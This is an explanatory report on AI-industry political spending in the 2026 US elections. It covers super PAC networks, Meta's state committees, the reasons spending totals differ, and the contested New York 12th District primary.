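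The network then pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Representative Buddy Carter was leaving the Georgia seat to run for the Senate. President Trump had already endorsed the candidates in Montana and Iowa, Aaron Flint and Chris McGowan. Backing a candidate Trump has endorsed is a fairly safe way to gain an ally in Congress, but it makes it harder to tell how much the network contributed to a win.

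In Illinois, the network supported Democrats. It spent about $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, a former representative who defeated several candidates to her left, and $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary. It also spent about $1 million each to support two sitting New York Democrats, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle.

An open safe seat is attractive because the winner may stay in Congress for many years, and a new member usually has fewer established donors than an incumbent. Paul Jorgensen, a campaign finance scholar, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI groups were trying to extend their reach within both parties, and that this would affect how members of Congress vote. That is plausible, but it remains a prediction because most of these candidates had not yet voted on AI in Congress.

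Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent, about $8.2 million, paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores. The network spent nothing to oppose Republicans.

Fairshake's method is to punish a few opponents, but Leading the Future chose only one. It could have found Republican targets, since Public First's Republican arm spent $7.9 million on the candidates it backed. More likely, Leading the Future avoided attacking Republicans because doing so might have angered the party that controlled Congress and the White House, whose support it needed for the national AI law it wanted. The network has not confirmed this.

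The network continued to favor safe seats in the general election. By October 26, it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, of which only Graham's was competitive. Critics told Sledge that the industry had underestimated public anger about AI and data centers. That probably played a part, but a network that wants allies in both parties always has a reason to avoid the races that decide control of Congress, because spending heavily on one party antagonizes the other. Public First also waited, and had spent only $1.1 million on general election races by then.

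### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action is a separate group that favors light regulation of AI. The Next Web reported in July that the group had promised to spend about $100 million on the midterms. Its reported donors include Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who made their fortune in cryptocurrency, and people close to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

Innovation Council Action seems to have been closer to the White House than Leading the Future was. Fox News reported in a headline that a new pro-AI group backed by Trump allies planned to spend $100 million on the midterms. The headline did not name the group, but the description and amount fit Innovation Council Action. According to the Campaign Legal Center, NBC News reported in October 2025 that Leading the Future had irritated the White House. Leading the Future planned to support candidates from both parties, which gave Trump's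 allies a reason to want their own group.

Innovation Council Action's $100 million was a pledge, and Brockman's missing $25 million shows why pledges should not count as spending. Half of that $100 million would have roughly matched the $50.7 million that Leading the Future and Public First together spent on the primaries. Bot Mutiny, following The Intercept, calls those groups the two leading AI networks, so Innovation Council Action probably spent far less on congressional primaries. This comparison excludes any money it spent on issue advertising or state races.

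## Why did Meta put its money into state races?

Meta gave $65 million to committees that work on state elections and later took back $25 million. The original sum was well above the $40 million Anthropic gave Public First Action. Meta's money came from the company itself, whereas almost all of Leading the Future's came from four individuals.

Meta relies on an ordinary connected PAC to give money to members of Congress. That PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members from 2021 to 2026, split almost evenly between the parties, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta put about 98 times as much into its state committees.

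### Four committees and their main donor

Meta's first committee was Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. It was meant to support candidates who favor AI and oppose strict regulation, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

In September 2025, Meta added a national committee for state races, the American Technology Excellence Project. Quartz (2025) reported that Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, leads the committee and that Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, helps manage it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republican officials.

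Two groups followed in February 2026, one for each party, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Leading the Future's arms are split the same way.

| Committee | Candidates it supports | Meta's money before refunds | Where it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Either party, in many states | $45 million | Normally the IRS |
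| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Either party, in California | $20 million | California's secretary of state |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | Through the national committee | States where it is active |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | Through the national committee | States where it is active |

Meta's gifts to the national and California committees add up to the full $65 million, so its money for the two party groups must have come through the national committee.

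None of the four committees appears in the FEC data on which most counts of AI spending are based. If Making Our Tomorrow pays for an advertisement in an Illinois legislative race, the only sponsor named in it is Making Our Tomorrow. A voter can find the national committee in that group's state report, and Meta in the national committee's own report. Meta's name is therefore on the public record, though finding it takes some work. With Public First Action, the search usually ends at a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors.

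### Inconsistent laws, data centers and children

When the national committee launched, Brian Rice, Meta's vice president for public policy, cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" as the reason. By then, 38 states had adopted AI laws in 2025, according to Quartz. California lawmakers alone had considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI since December 2024, Route Fifty (2026) reported.

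Meta's state spending is better suited to getting lighter rules in particular states than to getting the same rules everywhere. Differences between state laws are a real burden for a company that offers the same products everywhere, but electing friendly legislators in Texas, Illinois and California can't make fifty states agree. Only a federal law could do that. Until Congress passes one, Meta's spending can at best stop some new laws from adding to the differences, though one large state can also influence others, as California did with New York's RAISE Act.

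Data centers give Meta a more local reason to care who sits in a legislature. The company was building three AI data centers in Texas, one of the first two states where its committees spent money. Anastasakos (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that the committees were especially active in states considering AI laws or a moratorium on data centers. Moving a half-built data center to another state is harder than adapting software to a new disclosure rule.

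Rules on children's use of social media are another possible motive. Josh Lowenthal, a California Assembly member who had written bills to regulate social media, said at an event hosted by children's safety advocates that the new money frightened him. He predicted that within three years it would be entrenched enough to change the makeup of the legislature for a generation, according to *Woke up the sleeping giant* (2026), a Politico article.

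Meta has more at stake in children's safety rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't depend on social media. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, Meta would have to deal with state legislators, because the bill leaves protections for minors to them. But there is no direct evidence that Meta chose candidates for their views on children's safety, so this explanation is weaker than the one about data centers.

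California was also attractive in 2026 because term limits were forcing out Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed several bills that technology companies opposed. Companies that had relied on his veto had more reason to stop bills before they reached his successor.

### Why the same money goes further in a legislature

State districts usually have fewer residents than congressional ones, and each seat is a larger share of its chamber. The table uses 2020 census populations and a hypothetical donor who spends $1 million in each of ten races.

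| Chamber | Seats | Residents per seat | Spending per resident | Ten seats as a share of the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House | 435 | 761,000 | $1.31 | 2.3% |
| California Assembly | 80 | 494,000 | $2.02 | 12.5% |
| Texas House | 150 | 194,000 | $5.15 | 6.7% |
| Illinois House | 118 | 109,000 | $9.21 | 8.5% |

With the same $10 million, a donor can spend seven times as much per resident in an Illinois state race as in a congressional race. In California, the gain is mostly a larger share of the votes, because ten allies make up an eighth of the Assembly.

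Actual spending supports the same conclusion. Outside groups had spent more than $128 million on California's legislative races by October 29, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, an analysis for the news site CalMatters (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). With 80 Assembly seats and 20 Senate seats on the ballot, that averaged about $1.3 million per seat. Meta's $65 million would have matched all outside spending in about 50 average races, but it would have paid for only eight campaigns the size of Leading the Future's against Alex Bores.

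That average overstates spending on a typical seat because a few contests attracted several million dollars each. Outside groups spent $74.2 million on legislative races in 2022, so the total grew by more than 70 percent in four years.

Contribution limits don't explain the difference between state and federal races. Individuals may give a California legislative candidate up to $5,900 per election, so it would take 170 donors giving the maximum to match a $1 million outside campaign, compared with 286 in a race for Congress.

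The same money does little in a large statewide contest such as the governor's race. Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee, less than outside groups spent on the average legislative seat. Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran against him in the primary, had spent $195 million on advertising by late May, according to *Tom Steyer's $195 million political advertising spend breaks record* (Blood, 2026). Technology donors also favored San Jose Mayor Matt Mahan. Outside groups spent more than $21 million to help him, but he won less than 4 percent of the vote, according to *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026).

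### Texas and Illinois

Meta's committees began spending in Texas and Illinois in February 2026, shortly before both states' March primaries. In Texas they supported Republicans, and in Illinois they entered at least four races for the state legislature. Republicans control the Texas legislature and Democrats control the one in Illinois. Spending before the primary is usual in safe seats, because the primary generally decides who wins them.

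After refunds, the national committee had kept at most $23 million of Meta's original $45 million. Unless Meta gave more later, no more than that amount of its money could have gone to Texas, Illinois and all the other states outside California combined. The often repeated figure of $65 million is therefore a poor guide to what the company spent on elections.

### Who paid in California?

Technology companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, before most of the campaigning had begun, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech spends big in California* (2026). Meta spent nearly $30 million of that, including the gift to its own committee and at least $4.6 million on lobbying.

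Johnson and Kimelman found that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to the outside groups active in legislative races. These interests wholly or partly funded five of the ten PACs that spent the most. After the election, Wolffe (2026) wrote in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* that Silicon Valley companies and investors, including Meta, had spent a total of at least $50 million.

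Two new committees, California Leads and Grow California, accounted for most of the $50 million and for 30 percent of independent expenditures on legislative races. Both supported moderate Democrats over candidates further to the left, but they had different donors.

California Leads spent $17 million. Meta and Google gave it $5 million each early in the year, and it also received money from the venture capital firm of Ron Conway, who funds Leading the Future's Democratic arm. Meta's gift was in addition to the $65 million for its own committees. Political operatives, including Newsom's longtime adviser Nathan Click, run California Leads and say its donors don't choose candidates. Even if that is true, the operatives know who funds them and can easily guess what Meta and Google would like.

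Grow California spent more, $24 million, but its money was not part of Meta's campaign for lighter AI rules. Its main donors, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, wanted to reduce the power of labor unions. Larsen also told Politico that a proposed tax on billionaires had awakened wealthy Californians politically.

Google's spending is also separate from that of its co-founder Sergey Brin. The company's main known election spending was through California Leads, and the company spent more than $3.5 million on technology lobbying. Brin was a top donor to Building a Better California, a committee that gave $158.5 million to the campaign against the billionaire tax. That is more than all outside groups had spent on legislative races by October 29, but the tax had little to do with AI.

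Some of Meta's money also reached campaigns through organizations that voters would not associate with the company. California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2026), lists Meta as a top donor to the California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee. That committee gave $100,000 to South Bay Teachers and Health Care Providers, a group that supported Sara Deen for the Assembly. Meta's money was mixed with that of other donors and the association made its own choices, so Meta did not necessarily want to help Deen. California's rules let voters see who funds a committee's largest contributors.

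### The California results

Outside money most clearly transformed the race in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, had the support of the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Her own polling in April showed her comfortably ahead of Mark Pulido, a Cerritos city council member.

Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000, and two local cardrooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño. Pulido reached the general election and won the seat. Briceño told Wolffe that he got past the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me."

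Meta probably paid for a fairly small part of that campaign. California Leads spent more than $1.25 million on Pulido, by Firstenberg's count, and Google and others shared that cost. Grow California spent more than $1 million on digital ads for Pulido and more than $1.4 million on ads against Briceño. Firstenberg, who writes for a group critical of technology donors, reports that Briceño had called for regulating AI.

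California Leads also spent more than $1.66 million on Andrae Gonzales, a city council member in Bakersfield, and more than $820,000 on David Penaloza, who held a similar post in Santa Ana. Its candidates generally came from local politics and had no obvious connection to technology. Firstenberg calculates that 11 of the 12 legislative candidates supported by California Leads and Grow California got through the primary.

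Two days after that primary, the columnist Erika D. Smith (2026) named the technology industry as one of its losers in *Tech Bet Big on California*. Her verdict made sense for the governor's race, where Mahan had failed badly, but not for the legislature. In November, at least nine Democrats with business support won seats, as did almost all of the candidates favored by the new technology-funded groups. The winners included Scott Sakakihara in Senate District 10, according to *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Holtzclaw, 2026). *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) lists Annalisa Perea of Fresno, whom a Meta-funded committee had supported, as an Assembly member-elect.

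This record is less impressive than it looks because the groups mostly supported Democrats in districts that Democrats were almost certain to win, political analysts told KQED (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, 2026). The groups also lost at least one expensive race. Jackie Elward, a union-backed city council member from Rohnert Park, won Assembly District 12 although a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million on a Democratic rival. That description fits Grow California, so her victory was probably a defeat for Larsen and Draper rather than Meta.

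### Why did Meta take back $25 million?

The national committee returned $22 million to Meta in two payments in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. The refunds reduced Meta's total from $65 million to $40 million. The New York Times reported them on October 16, less than three weeks before the election.

According to Anastasakos, a Meta spokesperson described the refunds as part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions. Anastasakos compared the refunds with Greg Brockman's canceled second gift to Leading the Future, but Meta had already paid and got some of its money back.

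Public hostility may have contributed. Sledge reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Meta could reasonably have worried that its support was becoming a burden to the state politicians it wanted as allies.

A simpler explanation is the election calendar. By July, the primaries in Texas, Illinois and California were over, so the most useful time to spend money on safe seats had passed. But this doesn't fully explain the refunds, since the committees could have kept the money for the next election.

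Meta took back almost half of its contributions to the national committee but only 15 percent of those to the California one. Meta has not explained its decision, but the difference suggests that it lost more interest in other states than in California, where the legislature was still considering many AI and data center bills.

### Few direct fights with the safeguards side

The two large AI networks fought over Bores, but Meta's state campaign had no similar fight. Public First Action's super PACs concentrated on Congress rather than the state races where Meta's committees worked. A company that supports a little-known legislative candidate also has less need to attack a prominent author of AI laws, so its opponents have less reason to respond.

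In California, labor unions were the more regular opponents of the technology groups. They supported Elward and many of the other progressives the groups tried to defeat. AI was one issue between them, along with taxes, business regulation and the unions' influence over the Democratic Party.

The national division fits California poorly, as Larsen's donations show. His money helped Bores and Manny Rutinel in other states, but in California he financed Grow California, which attacked Briceño and another labor organizer, Jessie Lopez, even though both wanted to regulate AI.

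The companies themselves sometimes took the same side. According to the FPPC, Meta's California committee gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000. Anthropic's promise to keep its gifts to Public First Action out of candidate elections did not cover ballot measures, so its corporate money did reach at least one campaign in November.

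## How much AI money was there, and why do the totals differ?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the researcher Molly White runs. It is the best available total for advertising for and against federal candidates. Other published totals for the same election cycle range from less than $12 million to about $300 million, mostly because they measure different things.

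### Money promised and money spent

Two totals for AI money in the midterms, $185 million and $300 million, circulated in April 2026. According to Transformer, AI super PACs had spent only $11.71 million on federal races by April 10.

Pledges could have added up to $300 million by then, although gifts on the public record could not. Axios reported that Leading the Future put its own total at more than $140 million. Meta had given $65 million to its state committees. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) had just described the launch of Innovation Council, the group planning that effort, led by a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House. Together these sums come to about $305 million. The lower total of $185 million could be the $100 million that Leading the Future announced at its launch, plus Meta's $65 million and Anthropic's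 first $20 million, though other combinations would also produce it.

Much of this money was never spent on an election. The Brockmans did not make their second gift to Leading the Future, and Meta took back $25 million. In late May, the New York Times reported that Leading the Future and Public First had spent nearly $24 million and promised more than $100 million more (Goddard 2026, *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms*). Their super PACs then spent only about $40 million more on federal races.

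CNBC reported in July that the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June and had raised more than $200 million. The spending figure came from FEC records, but the groups themselves supplied the fundraising totals, which included money held by nonprofits.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Transfers between committees can inflate fundraising totals. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) covers the lead super PAC's first months, from August to December 2025. The committee received $50.3 million, paid out $11 million and kept $39.3 million. It sent $10 million of the $11 million to its Democratic and Republican arms, which reported it as receipts. Adding up the three committees' receipts therefore overstates the network's fundraising by $10 million.

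Readers could make a similar mistake with the front page of White's *Tech Influence Watch*. In October, it showed $526.6 million in contributions from the crypto and AI industries, $352.2 million held by committees focused on those industries, and $182.6 million spent on federal elections. White warns readers not to add these figures, which would total more than $1 billion, because the same money appears in all three as it moves from donors to committees to elections. The contributions also include ordinary gifts to parties and candidates from people who work in either industry, so not all of that money was meant to influence AI or crypto policy.

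Reporting delays can cause the opposite problem, making a group appear to have spent more than it raised. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* listed Public First's super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions* attributes such gaps to donations having later reporting deadlines than spending.

### Which groups and races count?

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, found that AI super PACs spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Of that, Leading the Future spent $23.5 million and Public First spent $16.6 million. The remaining $3.2 million is close to the $3.3 million that Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent to support Alex Bores.

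At about the same time, Transformer put the total at more than $50 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Transformer attributed $22 million to groups that favor light regulation and nearly $28 million to groups that favor safeguards.

The choice of source therefore changes which side appears to have spent more. The light-regulation side was ahead by at least $3 million in OpenSecrets' figures, but the safeguards side was ahead by almost $6 million in Transformer's. Timing may explain some of the difference, because spending rose quickly before the New York primary on June 23. But OpenSecrets already had the higher figure for the light-regulation side, so Transformer probably also included more groups that favor safeguards. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its staff choose which committees to follow using federal filings,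 news reports and company disclosures.

Even a careful list of AI groups can miss AI money, such as the $2 million that Public First Action gave to Latino Victory Fund. FEC records attribute the fund's Colorado advertisements to the fund alone, which most people would not consider an AI group.

The totals also differ because some leave out state races. Tech Influence Watch covers only federal elections because, White writes, she lacks the capacity to reconcile 50 separate state reporting systems. Its totals therefore leave out Meta's state committees, one of which spent $1.2 million in Texas state primaries, according to The Texas Tribune. They also leave out the money Leading the Future sent to help Byron Donalds run for governor of Florida.

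*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Tech Influence Watch's mid-August totals for AI committees were $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent on federal races. In July, Business Insider had published a higher spending total of $65 million. That figure probably included state races or more groups, since the same committees' cumulative federal spending could not have fallen.

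Broader definitions produce much larger fundraising totals. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 groups as of June 12, based on FEC, IRS and other public data. The Nation reported more than $321 million in combined AI and crypto money across 14 federal and state super PACs.

None of these totals includes everything that nonprofits spent. Public First Action says it had raised roughly $100 million, and about $74 million of that had not gone to super PACs by the end of September. That is almost as much as the $79 million that all the AI super PACs spent on federal races, though the group may not have spent all of it. The $79 million is therefore a minimum for AI political spending in 2026.

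### What the main groups promised, raised and spent

The table uses the latest available figure for each group. Leading the Future's fundraising total is Citation Needed's figure minus $5 million that appears to be a transfer within the network. A dash means the group announced no target.

| Group | Promised or announced | Raised | Spent on federal races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | More than $140 million (April 2026) | About $76 million by its super PACs (early December); nonprofit undisclosed | $37.6 million (early December) |
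| Public First network | $50–100 million (reported plan, November 2025) | About $100 million by the nonprofit, by its own account (July); $29.7 million by the super PACs, mostly from the nonprofit (September 30) | $26.4 million (December 1) |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million (March 2026) | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Meta's state committees | – | $65 million from Meta, or $40 million after refunds (October) | None reported |
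| AnthroPAC | – | $0.40 million (October 14) | $0.32 million, nearly all in contributions (October 14) |

The two large networks spent $64 million of the $79 million. Smaller groups spent the other $15 million or so, including roughly $4.3 million that You Can Push Back spent on Bores and Manny Rutinel. Leading the Future's network spent $11 million more than Public First's, but if most of the smaller groups favored safeguards, the pro-safeguards side spent slightly more overall.

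Stan reports that Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Its super PACs raised about $76 million and spent $37.6 million on federal races, so around $18 million must have gone elsewhere, probably to staff, consultants, its Florida committee and its nonprofit.

Innovation Council Action's spending is the hardest to measure. In April, Axios described the group as a 501(c)(4), backed by David Sacks, that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Much of its spending may therefore not appear in federal records.

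### AnthroPAC's share

AnthroPAC's $321,669 was equal to about 0.4 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent. Its gifts to candidates alone, $198,250, were equal to 0.25 percent. AnthroPAC's money is not part of the $79 million, because that total covers independent expenditures and AnthroPAC gave directly to campaigns and committees.

AnthroPAC was also a small donor among those that gave directly to candidates. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists contributions from AI companies and executives to candidates in races where AI super PACs did not advertise. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska received $231,300, more than AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates. The 20 candidates on the list received about $2 million in total.

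However, a dollar given to a candidate buys more airtime than a dollar spent on independent advertising, because broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election, while super PACs pay market prices. A contribution also helps the donor gain access to the candidate.

An independent expenditure can pay for ads attacking a candidate, which a contribution cannot do directly. But the candidate it is meant to help can't refuse the spending or correct a bad ad.

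AnthroPAC's $198,250 would have paid for only a small advertising campaign in one congressional race, but as direct gifts it reached 81 candidates. The 0.4 percent figure is therefore a good measure of AnthroPAC's size but not of its influence.

AnthroPAC also follows the older approach. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from executives' personal donations and company PACs. She called the AI groups' more aggressive spending "a real experiment."

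### How AI compares with other big spenders

The crypto industry's super PACs spent $170.5 million across 100 seats, more than twice the AI total, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). They spent $125.5 million supporting Republicans and $45 million supporting Democrats. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, which some readers could mistake for AI spending alone.

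By October, the AI and crypto industries' spending had overlapped in 24 races, most often through Defend American Jobs, the crypto network's Republican arm, and American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm. Andreessen Horowitz has large investments in both industries and supported both efforts.

The super PAC of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, spent $32 million on one Senate primary in Michigan, where its preferred candidate lost, according to Campaigns & Elections' *5 Ad Buys Worth Watching This Cycle*. That was more than Public First's super PACs spent on all their federal races. AIPAC's total for the cycle was higher because it was active in many other contests.

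Elon Musk's America PAC spent $86.7 million in 42 general election races that had a declared winner by November 13, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). That is more than Tech Influence Watch's total for all AI super PACs over the whole cycle, so the total can't include this spending, even though Musk also owns the AI company xAI.

President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., was even bigger, paying out $471 million in 2026 through November 23, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). However, PaidForPolitics found only $41.3 million in outside spending by MAGA Inc. itself in decided general election races. Much of the rest may have gone to other committees, so the $471 million is not directly comparable to the AI groups' advertising.

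All outside groups spent about $4 billion on House and Senate races, including $777 million in primaries, by PaidForPolitics' count. The AI super PACs spent $79 million, about 2 percent of the $4 billion. Campaigns and groups of all kinds had raised more than $16 billion before Election Day, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The AI super PACs' spending equaled about half a percent of that.

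The AI groups concentrated their spending on primaries, which these averages don't show. The two large networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, by Sledge's count, or about 6.5 percent of all outside money in those races. They spent only about $13 million on the general election, around 0.4 percent of the outside money.

The two networks also concentrated their primary spending, with more than two-fifths of it, $21.3 million, going to support or oppose Bores. AI super PACs spent an average of about $1.2 million on each of the 68 seats, but the average falls below $900,000 if his race is excluded.

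## What happened in New York's 12th District?

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District on June 23, 2026, was the only race that both large AI networks fought hard. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and the Public First network spent more to support him. He lost by 4,303 votes to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

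The district covers the middle of Manhattan, including the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It has more than six times as many registered Democrats as Republicans, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Only registered Democrats could vote in the primary. The seat was open because Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. Eight candidates ran to replace him.

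### Two front-runners with similar views on AI

Bores, 35, represents part of the East Side in the State Assembly. He used to work for the data company Palantir and says he quit over its work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). He told The Cornell Daily Sun (2025) that he wanted a national law like the RAISE Act and would "massively fund and expand" the federal AI safety body created under President Biden.

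Lasher, 44, represents part of the Upper West Side and had worked for Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg. He ran mainly on his experience, housing and the cost of living. But he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In an interview with The New Yorker, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed.

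The two other leading candidates were better known nationally. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, called for Democrats who would speak plainly about the cost of living, corruption and the Constitution (Peltz and Izaguirre, 2026, *Jack Schlossberg, Kennedy scion and sardonic social media star, loses in bid*). George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, promised to serve one term and devote it to impeaching President Trump. Neither made AI policy a main theme, though Schlossberg joined Lasher in attacking the cryptocurrency money behind Bores.

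### How the spending grew

Bores entered the race in October 2025. By November 17, the super PAC Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, was by then arguing that the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety. In January, Bores sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter over an advertisement that he said contained false statements. City & State (2026) reported that the super PAC did not back down.

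Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had spent $1.1 million against Bores by February 19, according to Bloomberg Government. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, then entered the race with $450,000. The table shows how the totals grew. Its March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, the June 4 figures from Transformer's tracker and the June 17 figures from Brown and colleagues.

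| Date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, without the $3.5 million Chris Larsen had pledged |
| Final | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

The final figures come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary based on FEC data, and match the rounded totals Rogelberg reported.

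About half of the spending against Bores and 70 percent of the spending for him came in the last three weeks. Think Big had spent $6.46 million against him by June 9, according to its FEC (2026) filing, about $2.3 million more than the tracker had shown on June 4.

Bores's supporters sometimes overstated how much was spent against him. The headline of Bores's June article, listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026) page, put the figure at $10 million. His campaign said Leading the Future had pledged that much, but the final total was almost $2 million lower.

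The super PACs supporting Bores spent $19.26 million, or about $512 for each vote he received. His own campaign had spent less than $1.9 million by June 3.

### The smaller groups

Two other groups gave Bores substantial help. One was You Can Push Back, funded solely by Larsen, an Anthropic investor. According to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026), Larsen told the New York Times that Think Big's attacks disgusted him and that he wanted to be a counterweight.

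Dream NYC had raised $402,510 by the end of March, including $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer. The group's spending for Bores rose from $581,549 on June 4 to $1.67 million by June 10, according to its FEC (2026) filing. It must have raised or borrowed more than $1.2 million after March to pay for this.

Employees of other AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer had counted $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees, even though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund the attacks on Bores. Microsoft and Meta employees gave a combined $39,250.

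Bloomberg put $10 million into Stand for New York, a super PAC that backed Lasher, his former aide. Nuestro PAC, a group outside the two AI networks that says it promotes Latino interests, had spent more than $3 million against Lasher by June 19, although none of the leading candidates was Latino.

City & State suggested that Nuestro PAC's campaign might be part of the AI fight because one of the PAC's donors, Somos PAC, had recently received a large gift from a fund belonging to former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. That is weak evidence, since Somos PAC has other reasons to support a Latino group and nobody has shown that Schmidt's money was meant for this race.

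### Why the published totals differ

Sledge's $21.3 million figure covers only the two large networks. Public First spent roughly $13 million and Leading the Future roughly $8 million, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Rogelberg's $27 million figure also includes Larsen's group and the other committees that supported Bores.

The table builds up the total from these figures, with small differences due to rounding.

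| Spending | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network, for Bores | $13.1 million | $13.1 million |
| Leading the Future network, against Bores | $8.2 million | $21.3 million |
| You Can Push Back, for Bores | $3.3 million | $24.6 million |
| Dream NYC and smaller groups, for Bores | $2.8 million | $27.4 million |
| Stand for New York, for Lasher | $10 million | $37.4 million |
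| Nuestro PAC, against Lasher | At least $3 million | At least $40.4 million |

The last line is close to the $39 million in outside spending that Campbell and Wuthmann found in FEC records on election night. Support for Bores comes to about $16 million if only Larsen's group is left out, so an account that gives a total of around $15 million probably excludes that group. Michigan Public also gave $15 million just before the vote, but as the total for both sides combined. The Information's figure of nearly $30 million may include Nuestro PAC.

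Headlines about a war between Anthropic and OpenAI can mislead readers, because by their own accounts neither company financed this advertising.

Outside spending to support Bores or oppose Lasher came to at least $22 million, compared with about $18 million to support Lasher or oppose Bores.

### The polls and the result

In March, each network gave Transformer a poll that supported its case. Public First's poll had Bores narrowly ahead with 20 percent, and the group's co-founder Brad Carson said Bores was leading because of the attacks. Leading the Future's poll, taken the same week, had him third with 11 percent. A poll for Conway's campaign also gave Bores 11 percent.

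| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman for Leading the Future, February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Public Policy Polling for Public First, February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| GQR for Conway, February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Honan Strategy Group, April 16–22 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
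| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% | – |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Result, June 23 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | – |

All of these pollsters except Emerson work mainly for Democrats, and their samples of 300 to 608 voters were too small to identify a leader in most cases. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead in March, according to Transformer.

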